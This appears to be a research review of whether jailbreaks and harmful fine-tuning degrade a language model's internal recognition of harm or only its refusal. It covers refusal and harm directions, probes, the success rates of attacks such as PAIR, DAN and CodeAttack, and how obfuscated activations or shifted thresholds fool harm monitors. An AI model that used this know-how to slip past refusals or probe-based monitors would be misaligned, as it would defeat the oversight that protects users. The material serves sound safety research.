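# Attacks and fine-tuning that corrupt a language model's recognition of harm rather than its refusal

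## What it means to say a model recognises harm but fails to refuse

Companies that run large language models as chatbots give them safety training, which teaches them to decline requests for help with serious harm. If a safety-trained model still gives a user instructions for making a bomb, there are two possible explanations. The model may have internally recognised the request as harmful, just as it does when it declines, but failed to refuse. Or it may not have recognised the request as harmful, perhaps because the user wrapped it in a story, and answered it much as it would a harmless question.

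A model recognises harm when its internal state represents a request or text as harmful, whatever the model then does. Refusal means declining to help, together with the internal signal that leads to declining. The execution-failure account holds that unsafe answers occur when a model recognises harm but does not refuse. The recognition-corruption account holds that some attacks, and some kinds of further training, change or remove the recognition itself. Both are claims about measurable states inside a model, and neither requires the model to have opinions.

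Counting refusals cannot distinguish the two cases, because the bomb instructions look the same in both. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, points out that the cases call for opposite remedies. If the harm signal is intact but unused, developers should repair the link between the signal and the refusal. If the signal has degraded, they need more or better safety data. The study tried to determine which case applied by looking inside the model, but withdrew the attempt because its instrument wasn't good enough, which suggests that the measurement is hard.

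### Tokens, activations and the tools for reading them

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers, typically thousands long, called its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared channel, the residual stream, in which each layer reads the current vector and adds to it, so the activations at any depth are a running total of everything added so far. Some components of a layer, the attention heads, bring in information from other tokens, while others transform each token's vector separately. In chat models, the activations at a token can depend only on that token and the text before it.

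A chat model also receives more text than the user typed. Software wraps the request in a template, which adds a few marker tokens after the request to show that the user has finished and the reply should begin. These post-instruction tokens carry no content of their own.

Researchers read activations mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether the request was harmful. A probe usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares the result with a cut-off. A common measure of its quality is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After a model is altered, researchers can use either a frozen probe, trained on the original model and applied unchanged, or a refitted probe, trained afresh on the altered model's activations.

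A probe only reads activations, so researchers find out what a signal does by changing it. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another. *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat, gives a simple example. It uses 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that all ask, in identical form, how to make an object, such as a bomb or a gun in the harmful set and a pie or a teddy bear in the harmless one. The experimenter stores the activations from a harmful request, then runs a harmless one and replaces the activation at a chosen place with the stored one. If the model now refuses to explain how to make a pie, that one activation was enough to cause refusal.

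Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning are two kinds of attack that recur in this literature. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and harmful fine-tuning uses examples of compliance with harmful requests. A jailbreak changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning changes its parameters, so the two may affect harm recognition differently.

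### One formula, two directions

Much of the evidence rests on a very modest piece of arithmetic. Take a set of harmful requests, $D^+$, and a set of harmless ones, $D^-$. Run the model on all of them and record the activations $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$ for each request $x$ at one layer $\ell$ and one token position $t$. Average each set and subtract. In the notation of Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*:

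$$v^{(\ell,t)} = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(\ell,t)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(\ell,t)}(x)\right)$$

This is the difference-of-means direction, a unit vector that points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. It can be used as a probe, because $h \cdot v$ measures how far a new request's activations $h$ lie along it. It can also be used for steering. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations, with strength $\alpha$, pushes the model towards the harmful side, and replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$ removes their component along $v$.

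The formula became well known in this field through Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they computed the direction at the post-instruction tokens and chose the layer and position that worked best. Deleting the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They called it the refusal direction for convenience but noted that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

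A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. The directions were geometrically distinct, though steering with any of them had much the same effect. Referring to a single refusal direction is therefore a simplification, but it is good enough for most of what follows.

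The caveat about what the direction represents turned out to matter more. The formula compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. These two sets differ both in content and in what the model is about to do. Subtracting their averages captures whatever differs at the chosen position, so it can't separate these two differences.

Comparing activations at two token positions can separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. At the last token of the request, the model has processed everything the user asked but has not yet reached the markers that introduce a reply, so its activations there plausibly reflect mostly the request's content. At the last post-instruction token, the model is about to produce the first word of its answer, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", so the difference between harmful and harmless requests there should mostly reflect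 the coming behaviour. Subtracting the activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction a few tokens later. Chua and colleagues did this with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

The separation between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found them closest at around layer 12 and farthest apart from about layer 20 to layer 28. Researchers who measure harm in the middle of the network may therefore be unintentionally measuring a mix of harm and refusal.

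### The case for execution failure

The argument from token positions is only plausible so far. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) supplied the evidence for it in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the strongest statement of the execution-failure account. They worked with chat versions of Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, and started from the observation that these models refuse far fewer harmful requests if you strip the post-instruction tokens from the template. Part of the refusal process seems to happen at those tokens.

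To separate harm from refusal they needed requests where the two come apart. They collected harmful requests that a model answered anyway, and harmless ones that it refused, all of them worded plainly with no jailbreak. Then they looked at which group each odd case resembled, using roughly this score:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\, C_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\, C_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here each $C$ is the centre of a cluster of ordinary cases, and a positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the odd cases clustered by content at the last token of the request, where a harmful request that the model went on to answer was still grouped with the harmful requests. At the last post-instruction token, the same request was grouped with the ones the model answers. They also checked every other post-instruction token and the tokens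 just before the end of the request, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies the last request token as the only position where both kinds of odd case fell on the correct side in all the models. The model's "belief" that a request is harmful, as the paper uses the term, is only this score.

The paper raises an obvious objection to this. The later position may also encode harm, and the model may answer a harmful request because its classification of the request has changed to "harmless" by that point. Clustering cannot rule out this small-scale version of the recognition-corruption account.

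The steering test is meant to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request makes the models refuse it, so refusal alone can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to the request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, which pairs harm with an agreeable word and harmlessness with one that sounds like refusal. They illustrate the results with a user who wants to make a cake, for which the model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When the request is about a bomb, the model replies "Certainly" without steering, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "No".

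The part of this argument about the harmfulness direction is convincing. The same direction that makes a model refuse a harmless request makes it say "Certainly" here, which a direction that only produced refusing words could not do. In Llama2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular, which is consistent with this.

The other half is weaker than it looks. The answer for the cake was already "No", so a direction that pushes towards "No" would leave it unchanged, whatever it did to the model's underlying judgement. The refusal direction does push towards "No", since adding it in the bomb case also turned "Certainly" into "No". Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the refusal direction triggers refusing words directly and leaves the judgement unchanged. That is probably right, but the test doesn't clearly show it.

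The paper then measures the harmfulness and refusal signals under several families of jailbreak: strings of text added to the end of a request, rewordings that use persuasion, and ready-made prompt templates. The refusal score fell below zero across these families, while the harmfulness score stayed high for some of them. The paper's abstract accordingly claims that "certain jailbreak methods" lower the refusal signal without reversing the harm judgement. The conference slides drop the qualifier and say that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse them. The data support only the qualified claim, which allows that other jailbreaks may lower the harm signal. Chua and colleagues found attacks of both kinds.

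Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal was largely unchanged afterwards. This suggests that a model trained to give bomb instructions still represents the request as harmful. Their project page suggests that the refusal signal hardly changed either. If that holds up, the failure occurs after the point where they measured refusal, and the account of where execution fails needs some adjusting. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) later found partial support for the claim that the harmfulness signal survives. After harmful fine-tuning, a frozen probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, although its cut-off needed resetting.

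Zhao and colleagues also used this finding to build a classifier, Latent Guard. It classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into at the last request token, regardless of how the model responds. They found it comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, across jailbreak types. The widest gap they highlight is for persuasion prompts on Qwen2, where Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

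The 75% is impressive next to 17.8%, and it cuts the other way too. These were harmful requests that had successfully jailbroken the model. On a quarter of them, the model's own activations fell on the harmless side. By the paper's own definition of belief, the model did not recognise those requests as harmful, and execution failure cannot explain why it answered them. (It could be that the clusters are a crude instrument and a better probe would have found the harm.)

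Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied from one category of risk to another, whereas the refusal direction was more uniform. They suggest, but did not test, that this might help explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. If fine-tuning acts on a refusal signal that all topics share, damage in one area would spread to the rest.

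### Four meanings of recognition

Zhao and colleagues use several kinds of evidence: clusters, a detector, steering, and a question put to the model. Each corresponds to a different sense in which a model might "recognise" harm, and a model can recognise harm in one sense but not another. Many disagreements between studies arise from this difference in meaning.

In the weakest sense, a model recognises harm if the harm is *decodable*, meaning that a probe trained on the activations in question can sort harmful requests from harmless ones. The execution-failure account requires at least this. If refitted probes scored near 0.5 on the requests that an attacked model answers, that would be strong evidence against the account, because there would be no recognised harm for the model to act on. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's low accuracy doesn't show that a property is absent,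 since a different probe might find it.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that a probe is a separate program from the model it reads, so its accuracy does not show whether the model uses the same information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, it found places where a probe could read the count accurately but patching no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer at places where probes recovered little information about the count.

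Next, harm can be *flagged*, meaning that a fixed detector, with its direction and cut-off set in advance on the original model, still puts the request on the harmful side. Latent Guard tests for this, as does any frozen probe that a company might run as a monitor. A harmful request that lands on the harmless side is only provisional evidence against the execution-failure account, because all the scores, including those of harmless requests, may have fallen together without changing order. This is a threshold shift, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) records a clear case. Before treating a missed flag as evidence of corrupted recognition, one has to show that the scores of harmful requests moved relative to those of harmless ones.

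A model *uses* its recognition of harm when that recognition affects what it decides, which only intervening on its internal state can show. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the philosopher Harding's three conditions for saying that a network represents something. The network must contain the information, which a probe can show. It must use the information, so that removing it damages performance. It must also be capable of getting the information wrong, so that correcting the internal state improves performance. This last condition matches the recognition-corruption account almost exactly. If a disguised bomb request registers as harmless, restoring only the harm signal should bring the refusal back.

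The strongest evidence against the execution-failure account would be that restoring the harm signal restores refusal, because putting back a signal that was there all along should change little. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a pattern that favours the account, in which recognition normally leads to refusal but can also be strong without it. In two model families, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, steering models to read ambiguous prompts as harmful led to refusal in more than 93% of cases. But when the components that carry the refusal signal were disabled, even very strong amplification of the recognition signal produced no refusals.

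Experiments of this kind are hard to interpret. The experimenter has to choose a layer and a token position, and at a layer where the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide, restoring the harm signal may also add some of the refusal signal. A null result is ambiguous too, because the model may store the same information in several places and still use a copy that the experiment didn't change.

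Finally, harm can be *stated*, meaning that the model answers that the request is harmful when someone asks. A model that helps with the bomb but answers "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm would count against the execution-failure account. This sense is the easiest to test because it needs no access to activations, but I'd be inclined to trust it least if it were the only evidence.

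A model's answer to whether a request is harmful is itself an output, so whatever distorts its refusals can distort that answer too. Adding the refusal direction was enough to make a model answer "No" when asked this about a bomb. Asking about harm may also prompt a judgement that the request alone did not, so a model that answers "Certainly" may still have failed to recognise the harm when it wrote the instructions.

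## Harm signals inside models given disguised requests

A jailbreak may put a harmful request in a story, give the model a persona to play, or hide the request in computer code. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal harm signal persisted under some families of jailbreak, but other groups took similar measurements with more attacks and reached different conclusions.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) conducted an early survey, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, before Zhao and colleagues had separated the harm and refusal directions. They tried 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts, using four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful questions and harmless versions that ChatGPT had written using mostly the same words. In most of the models, the activations at the end of the prompt aligned clearly less with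 that direction for successful jailbreaks than for the same kind of request without a disguise.

The jailbreaks that lowered a model's harm signal the most did not succeed most often. The largest drops tended to come from two jailbreaks that mix the harmful request with innocent writing tasks. One of these, which asks for poems, worked on only 33% of prompts in Vicuna 13B, while a jailbreak that gives the model an amoral persona worked on 97%. In Qwen1.5 14B, another persona jailbreak also worked on 97% of prompts, though it lowered the harm signal rather little. Ball and colleagues concluded that suppressing the harm signal is probably not the only way to jailbreak a model.

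The mismatch may come from where the activations were measured. In the paper's examples, the two jailbreaks with the largest drops both end on an innocent task, so the text just before the measurement is harmless. Ball and colleagues also took the measurement at the tag that closes the user's turn, a post-instruction token where Arditi and colleagues had tied activations to refusal, so it could reflect refusal rather than recognition of harm. Ball and colleagues noticed the problem with this position and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of each question. The conclusions held, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

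### Attacks that look safe at the end of the prompt

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues make the much bolder claim that jailbreaks succeed by making harmful requests look safe inside the model. They used two sizes of Llama-2, two of Vicuna, and Llama-3-8B. These models are old because the first version of the paper, *JailbreakLens* (2024), already used the same five.

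To train their probes, He and colleagues took 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had GPT-4 turn each into a safe counterpart. For example, "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". They used 70% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. At each layer they trained three probes: a linear classifier, a probe that picks the nearer of two cluster centres, and a probe that applies a cut-off along the main axis of variation. All three read the last token of the prompt. In Llama-2-7b, their accuracy on the test pairs approached 99% after about layer 10.

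He and colleagues then ran the probes on seven kinds of jailbreak. They plot the probability that the probes classify each attack as safe at each layer, but do not give the values in a table. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most attacks as safe. In the last ten layers of Llama-2-7b, the classification varied by attack. DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction, was classified as safe throughout, as were ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which hide it inside another task or in code. AutoDAN and PAIR were classified as safe early on but as harmful by the end. GPTFuzz was near the boundary between safe and harmful.

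He et al. take the early-layer results as evidence that deceiving the model's perception of harm is the core mechanism of all these attacks. That inference is weak, because the probes had not yet reached their full accuracy in those layers. The late-layer results support a narrower claim, that some successful jailbreaks look safe at the end of the prompt and others don't. He et al. say nearly this in their discussion, where they describe successful attacks whose activations stay close to the harmful cluster.

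They also looked for the components that push the model towards refusing or agreeing. Multiplying the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix shows how strongly the head favours each possible next word. The refusal score of a component $c$ is the difference between two such numbers:

$$rs_c = F_c(x)\,W_U[\text{Sorry}] - F_c(x)\,W_U[\text{Sure}]$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is what the component adds for prompt $x$, and $W_U$ holds one column for each word. In Llama-2-7b, a head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and a head in layer 26 (the affirmation head) contributed most to agreeing to safe ones. The table shows how strongly each head responded to the jailbreaks, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's level on plain harmful prompts and the affirmation head's level on safe prompts.

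| Prompt | General kind of disguise | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | none | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| DeepInception | nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | machine-varied templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM | another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | encryption and code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | machine-varied personas | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG | optimised string of characters | 1.00 | 0.98 |
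| PAIR | rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |

These results contradict He and colleagues' own summary that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal component and strengthen the affirmation component. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength in Llama-2-7b, and AutoDAN barely changed the affirmation head. In the smaller Vicuna model, four of the seven attacks left the refusal head within about 1% of its normal level.

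Across prompts, the more a jailbreak strengthened the affirmation head and weakened the refusal head, the safer the probe rated it, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. Part of that correlation is built into the method, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the two words and then used those words to choose the heads, and the heads write into the same stream of activations that the probe reads. A probe that measured only readiness to refuse would show a similar correlation.

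There is some evidence that these probes measured refusal rather than harm. When He and colleagues translated the three probe directions into words, two of them gave words like "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. They take this as confirmation that the probes track safety, but "Sorry" is a word for refusing, and a direction that represented harm in the request would have no particular reason to produce it.

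### Reading harm and refusal separately

Chua and colleagues avoided this problem by reading harm and refusal at separate token positions. They projected successful examples of three attacks onto the harm and refusal directions. DAN is a persona prompt, PAIR uses another model to reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. Each attack produced a different pattern of projections in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

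DAN suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, as the execution-failure account predicts. CodeAttack suppressed both, and the model's representations of its prompts were close to those of benign prompts. On this reading, the model showed no sign of recognizing the request as harmful.

PAIR produced a stranger result. It drove the harm signal below zero, so the reworded requests looked even less harmful than benign ones. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording makes a request resemble educational material. Yet the refusal signal stayed active, and the model answered anyway. Neither account predicts this. If the refusal signal at the end of the prompt determined the response, the model would have refused, and it is odd for that signal to be active when the request looks so harmless. The paper's broader explanation, that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing signals before a refusal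 can start, doesn't cover a case where the refusal signal is on.

He and colleagues had found much the same in a different model, where PAIR did not weaken the refusal head. They also observed that models sometimes open with a refusal and then comply. This may be part of the explanation, because a reading at the end of the prompt would reflect the refusal but not the compliance that follows.

The patterns in Llama do not depend on the choice of layer. PAIR's harm reading was negative at nearly every depth, and CodeAttack's stayed near zero throughout. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less clear. CodeAttack again overlapped with benign prompts, but Chua and colleagues describe PAIR in one place as moderate to high on both directions and in another as negative on harm in both models. The two descriptions use somewhat different measures, which may explain the conflict. Either way, the claim that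 rewording suppresses recognition rests mainly on Llama.

All these attacks fit in a single prompt. In a multi-turn attack, the user approaches the harmful goal over several messages, each of which may look innocent by itself. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three automated multi-turn attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to ten turns per attempt. They measured how well a harmfulness direction separated harmful conversations from benign ones at the last token of the attacker's latest message. The separation, measured by AUROC, increased from the early turns to the late ones and was strongest in the middle and late layers.

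They also varied how much of the conversation they gave the model. Separation was generally best with the full history and worse with only the latest message. It also tended to fall when they pasted the whole conversation into one message. So the harm signal depends on the earlier messages and, to some degree, on how the conversation is split into turns.

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their evidence shows only that the harm can be decoded, not whether the harmful conversations would cross a cut-off set on ordinary requests. The direction that best separated harmful conversations from harmless ones came from multi-turn conversations, while directions computed from single requests were more erratic. A monitor calibrated on single requests could therefore miss a conversation whose harm a retrained probe would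 find. The paper also mentions that the harm signal may rise over time simply because attackers state their aim more openly towards the end.

The paper also reports that harm remains more separable than refusal. But its "refusal" direction contrasts successful attacks with failed ones, and the paper says in an appendix that this direction should not be treated as a direct measure of refusal. The comparison is therefore uneven, because telling an attack from a conversation about Grand Canyon entry fees should be easier than telling a successful attack from a failed one with the same goal. The paper's more useful finding is that the harm direction was only weakly aligned with this outcome direction, as one would expect if harm recognition and the decision to comply are partly separate.

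### Recognition that returns during the answer

A model goes on computing activations while it writes, so Chua and colleagues looked for harm and refusal directions in the answer as well as in the prompt. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: harmful answers, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction so that the model complied, ordinary helpful answers, and refusals. From these averages they computed

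$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \text{normalize}(\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}), \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \text{normalize}(\bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}})$$

With DAN and PAIR, the harm signal was strong during the answer, even though PAIR had suppressed it at the end of the request. With CodeAttack, it came back only partly, to a level between those of benign and plainly harmful text. Chua and colleagues say the model recognises harmful content while generating it but fails to turn that recognition into a refusal.

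This finding gives some support to both accounts. A model that registers harm in its own answer and keeps writing has failed in execution. But plain instructions for building a bomb are much easier to recognise as harmful than a disguised request for them, and by the time the model writes them it has already started to comply. For PAIR and CodeAttack, the results suggest that the model missed the harm when it read the request and recognised it only later, in its answer.

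Some details weaken this result. Chua and colleagues plotted each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes finding a signal more likely. The refusal signal also rose strongly during the DAN and PAIR answers, which is odd because the refusal direction was built to point away from harmful answers. In layer 27 of Qwen, the harm and refusal directions for the answer had a cosine similarity of 0.69, so a rise in one will usually look like a rise in the other.

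Husieva and Alvarez describe an earlier, contrasting result from Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), who tested Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, on Llama-3-8B. As the turns accumulated, the model's representation of its own final answer moved towards the benign region. The study used only five hand-made attacks on one model, but it suggests that recognition of harm does not always return when a model starts to write.

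### Training the two signals together

If models sometimes recognise harm without refusing, one obvious remedy is to tie the two signals together. Chua and colleagues built their training method, HARC, on this idea. It fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. For a harmful request, the main part of the training loss is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

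Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activations and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction, each measured at its own token position, and $m$ is a target level. The loss is zero only when both signals reach the target. For harmless requests, a corresponding loss penalises either signal if it rises above zero. The method applies the same losses during the answer. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

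This formula rewards both signals for being high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, but nothing in it makes refusal depend on harm. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. Still, the two directions became much more closely aligned in the trained layers.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the method adds to ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first four rows show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last row shows the share of harmless prompts that the model refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

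| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

HARC's clearest advantage, shown in the last row, is that it made the model much safer while reducing refusals of harmless requests. Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success fell from 63% to 13%. But ordinary fine-tuning gave most of the protection against PAIR and persuasion, so this drop isn't strong evidence that a broken link between harm and refusal was the original problem. Versions of HARC trained only on the prompt or only on the answer cut attack success by a similar amount overall, so the harm signal during the answer is apparently not essential to the protection.

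HARC's most informative failure is on CodeAttack, whose code-disguised requests still sat among the benign ones inside the model after training. Chua and colleagues explain that their loss can only amplify a signal that is already present, and these prompts offer almost none. This fits the view that such attacks corrupt the model's recognition of harm. The model could still be trained to resist them. When HARC was combined with training on pairs of better and worse answers, CodeAttack's success on Llama fell to 6%. On Qwen, the same combination reduced CodeAttack's success but made the other attacks more successful than with HARC alone. Someone with access to the model's parameters can also undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

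### Attack type, token position or probe

These studies could disagree because they used different attacks, read different tokens and trained different probes. Attack type matters, because readings differ between attacks even within one study. He and colleagues used the same probes and models throughout, yet in Llama-2-7b DeepInception looked safe while PAIR ended up looking harmful. Chua and colleagues found an equally sharp difference between DAN and CodeAttack. The two studies agree on requests disguised in code. CodeChameleon looked safe at every layer in He and colleagues' study, and CodeAttack fell among benign prompts in Chua and colleagues' study.

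A study's choice of attacks can also determine its result in advance. Some attacks alter the start of the answer but not the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) points out that the harm signal measured at the end of the prompt must then be the same with and without the attack.

PAIR, however, is classed as harmful in one study and harmless in the other. Token position probably explains this difference, since the attack type is the same. He and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, and their probe directions translate into words for agreeing and refusing. If that reading mostly reflects refusal, their PAIR result means that the refusal signal is on, as Chua and colleagues also found. The low harm signal appears only at the end of the request, where He and colleagues did not look. The two studies would then agree about PAIR and differ over what to call the signal.

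This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models, and PAIR writes new prompts for each target. The cleanest way to test the effect of token position is to read both tokens on the same prompts in the same model, as Zhao and colleagues did. If they had read only the later token, they would have concluded that every family of jailbreak makes a request look safe, including those that left the harm signal high at the earlier token.

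Harm readings taken at the last token of a request can depend on which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. A question mark and a full stop can therefore give different harm scores for reasons unrelated to harm. The direction still gave a usable signal among prompts with the same last token. But disguises often change how a request ends, and Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which may also end their sentences differently. Some of the apparent loss of recognition under a disguise could come from these different endings.

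A probe in a late layer can be similarly misleading, because it may detect a harmful meaning that formed too late to trigger a refusal. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that a word's harmful meaning can first form in layers after the one where refusal is best controlled (layer 12 in Llama-3-8B).

A probe's training data seems to matter more than its type. He and colleagues' three probes had similar accuracy on plain requests, but all of them learned from the same short, undisguised prompts. A long piece of code or fiction is unlike anything in that set, and a probe may classify it as safe simply because it is unfamiliar. Giving the model harmless requests in the same disguise would help test this. If they scored as low as the harmful ones, the disguise would have removed the distinction. If they scored even lower, the probe would still separate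 the two, and the disguise would only have shifted the scores relative to the threshold. Neither He and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues report this comparison, so even in the code attacks, the best examples of lost recognition, the probe may be wrong and the model may still recognize the harm.

### What the readings cannot show

Apart from the training results, the evidence that jailbreaks change recognition is correlational. A disguise changes a prompt's length, style and topic at once. If the harm signal and the refusal signal both fall, the first drop may have caused the second, or the disguise may have lowered each separately. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that their readings do not establish causes, as do He et al.

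Ball and colleagues and Chua and colleagues measured the harm signal in jailbreaks that had worked, which makes it even harder to tell whether a drop in the signal causes a jailbreak to succeed. If failed attempts with the same disguise lowered the signal just as much, the drop would not explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. Ball and colleagues took a step towards answering this by comparing success rates across types of jailbreak, and found no clear relationship between success rate and the drop in the harm signal.

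They also ran an intervention, though on a different signal. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change in activations that the disguise produced, then subtracted that average while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. Subtracting the average for one type, which restricts the model's writing style, cut the success rate on a mixed set of jailbreaks from 100% to below 1% in all four models. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% of the attacks working. So different disguises seem to shift activations in a common direction that helps them succeed. But the subtracted vector contains everything the disguise changed, including any effect on the model's signals for harm, refusal and willingness to follow instructions. Researchers have to change these one at a time to find out which restored the refusals, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026)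 attempts with controlled comparisons of role-play prompts.

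## What it shows when a harm probe is fooled

A harm probe can miss a disguised request because the model did not recognize the harm or because the probe is unreliable. The same ambiguity affects a finding by Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024). In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, they found that some activations look benign to harm probes while the model's output stays harmful, though ordinary jailbreaks rarely produce such activations.

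Activations are called obfuscated when the model is writing harmful text but a probe trained to detect harm in them does not detect it. A fooled probe has three possible explanations, and only one of them involves a loss of recognition, so obfuscated activations are weaker evidence for the recognition-corruption account than they appear.

When an attack fools a harm probe, the model may have lost its ability to recognize harm, so that its activations no longer differ between harmful and harmless text. Or it may still recognize harm, but the activations now differ along another direction or at another token or layer, or they fall on the wrong side of the probe's cut-off. The probe may also never have measured recognition. It may have learned something that accompanied harm in its training examples, such as the word "bomb", and the attack may have changed that instead.

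A refitted probe helps to show whether the model lost its recognition of harm or the recognition moved. The refitted probe should score near 0.5 if the recognition was lost, and about as well as the old probe originally did if it moved.

If the old probe never measured recognition, the refitted probe's score is weak evidence about recognition, because it can learn the same shortcut. It will score well wherever harmful and harmless examples use different words, whether or not the model recognises the harm. Researchers can test for this before any attack by giving the original model harmless requests worded like harmful ones and checking whether the probe can tell them from harmful ones. If it can't, its later failure isn't evidence about the model's recognition.

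### When every score moves together

The simplest way to fool a probe leaves the difference between harmful and harmless text untouched. Suppose a probe gives harmful requests an average score of +2 and harmless ones an average of −2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags anything above 0. The averages are then $d' = 4$ standard deviations apart. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the formula that turns this distance into an AUROC:

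$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, whose difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. In the example, the AUROC is $\Phi(2.83)$, or about 0.998. The probe catches $\Phi(2)$, about 98%, of the harmful requests and wrongly flags about 2% of the harmless ones.

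If every score then falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. They are still 4 standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is still 0.998. But the cut-off of 0 is now one standard deviation above the average for harmful requests, so the probe catches only 16% of them. Anyone who looked only at the flags would conclude that the model had stopped recognising most harm. Moving the cut-off to −3 restores the original performance exactly, without retraining.

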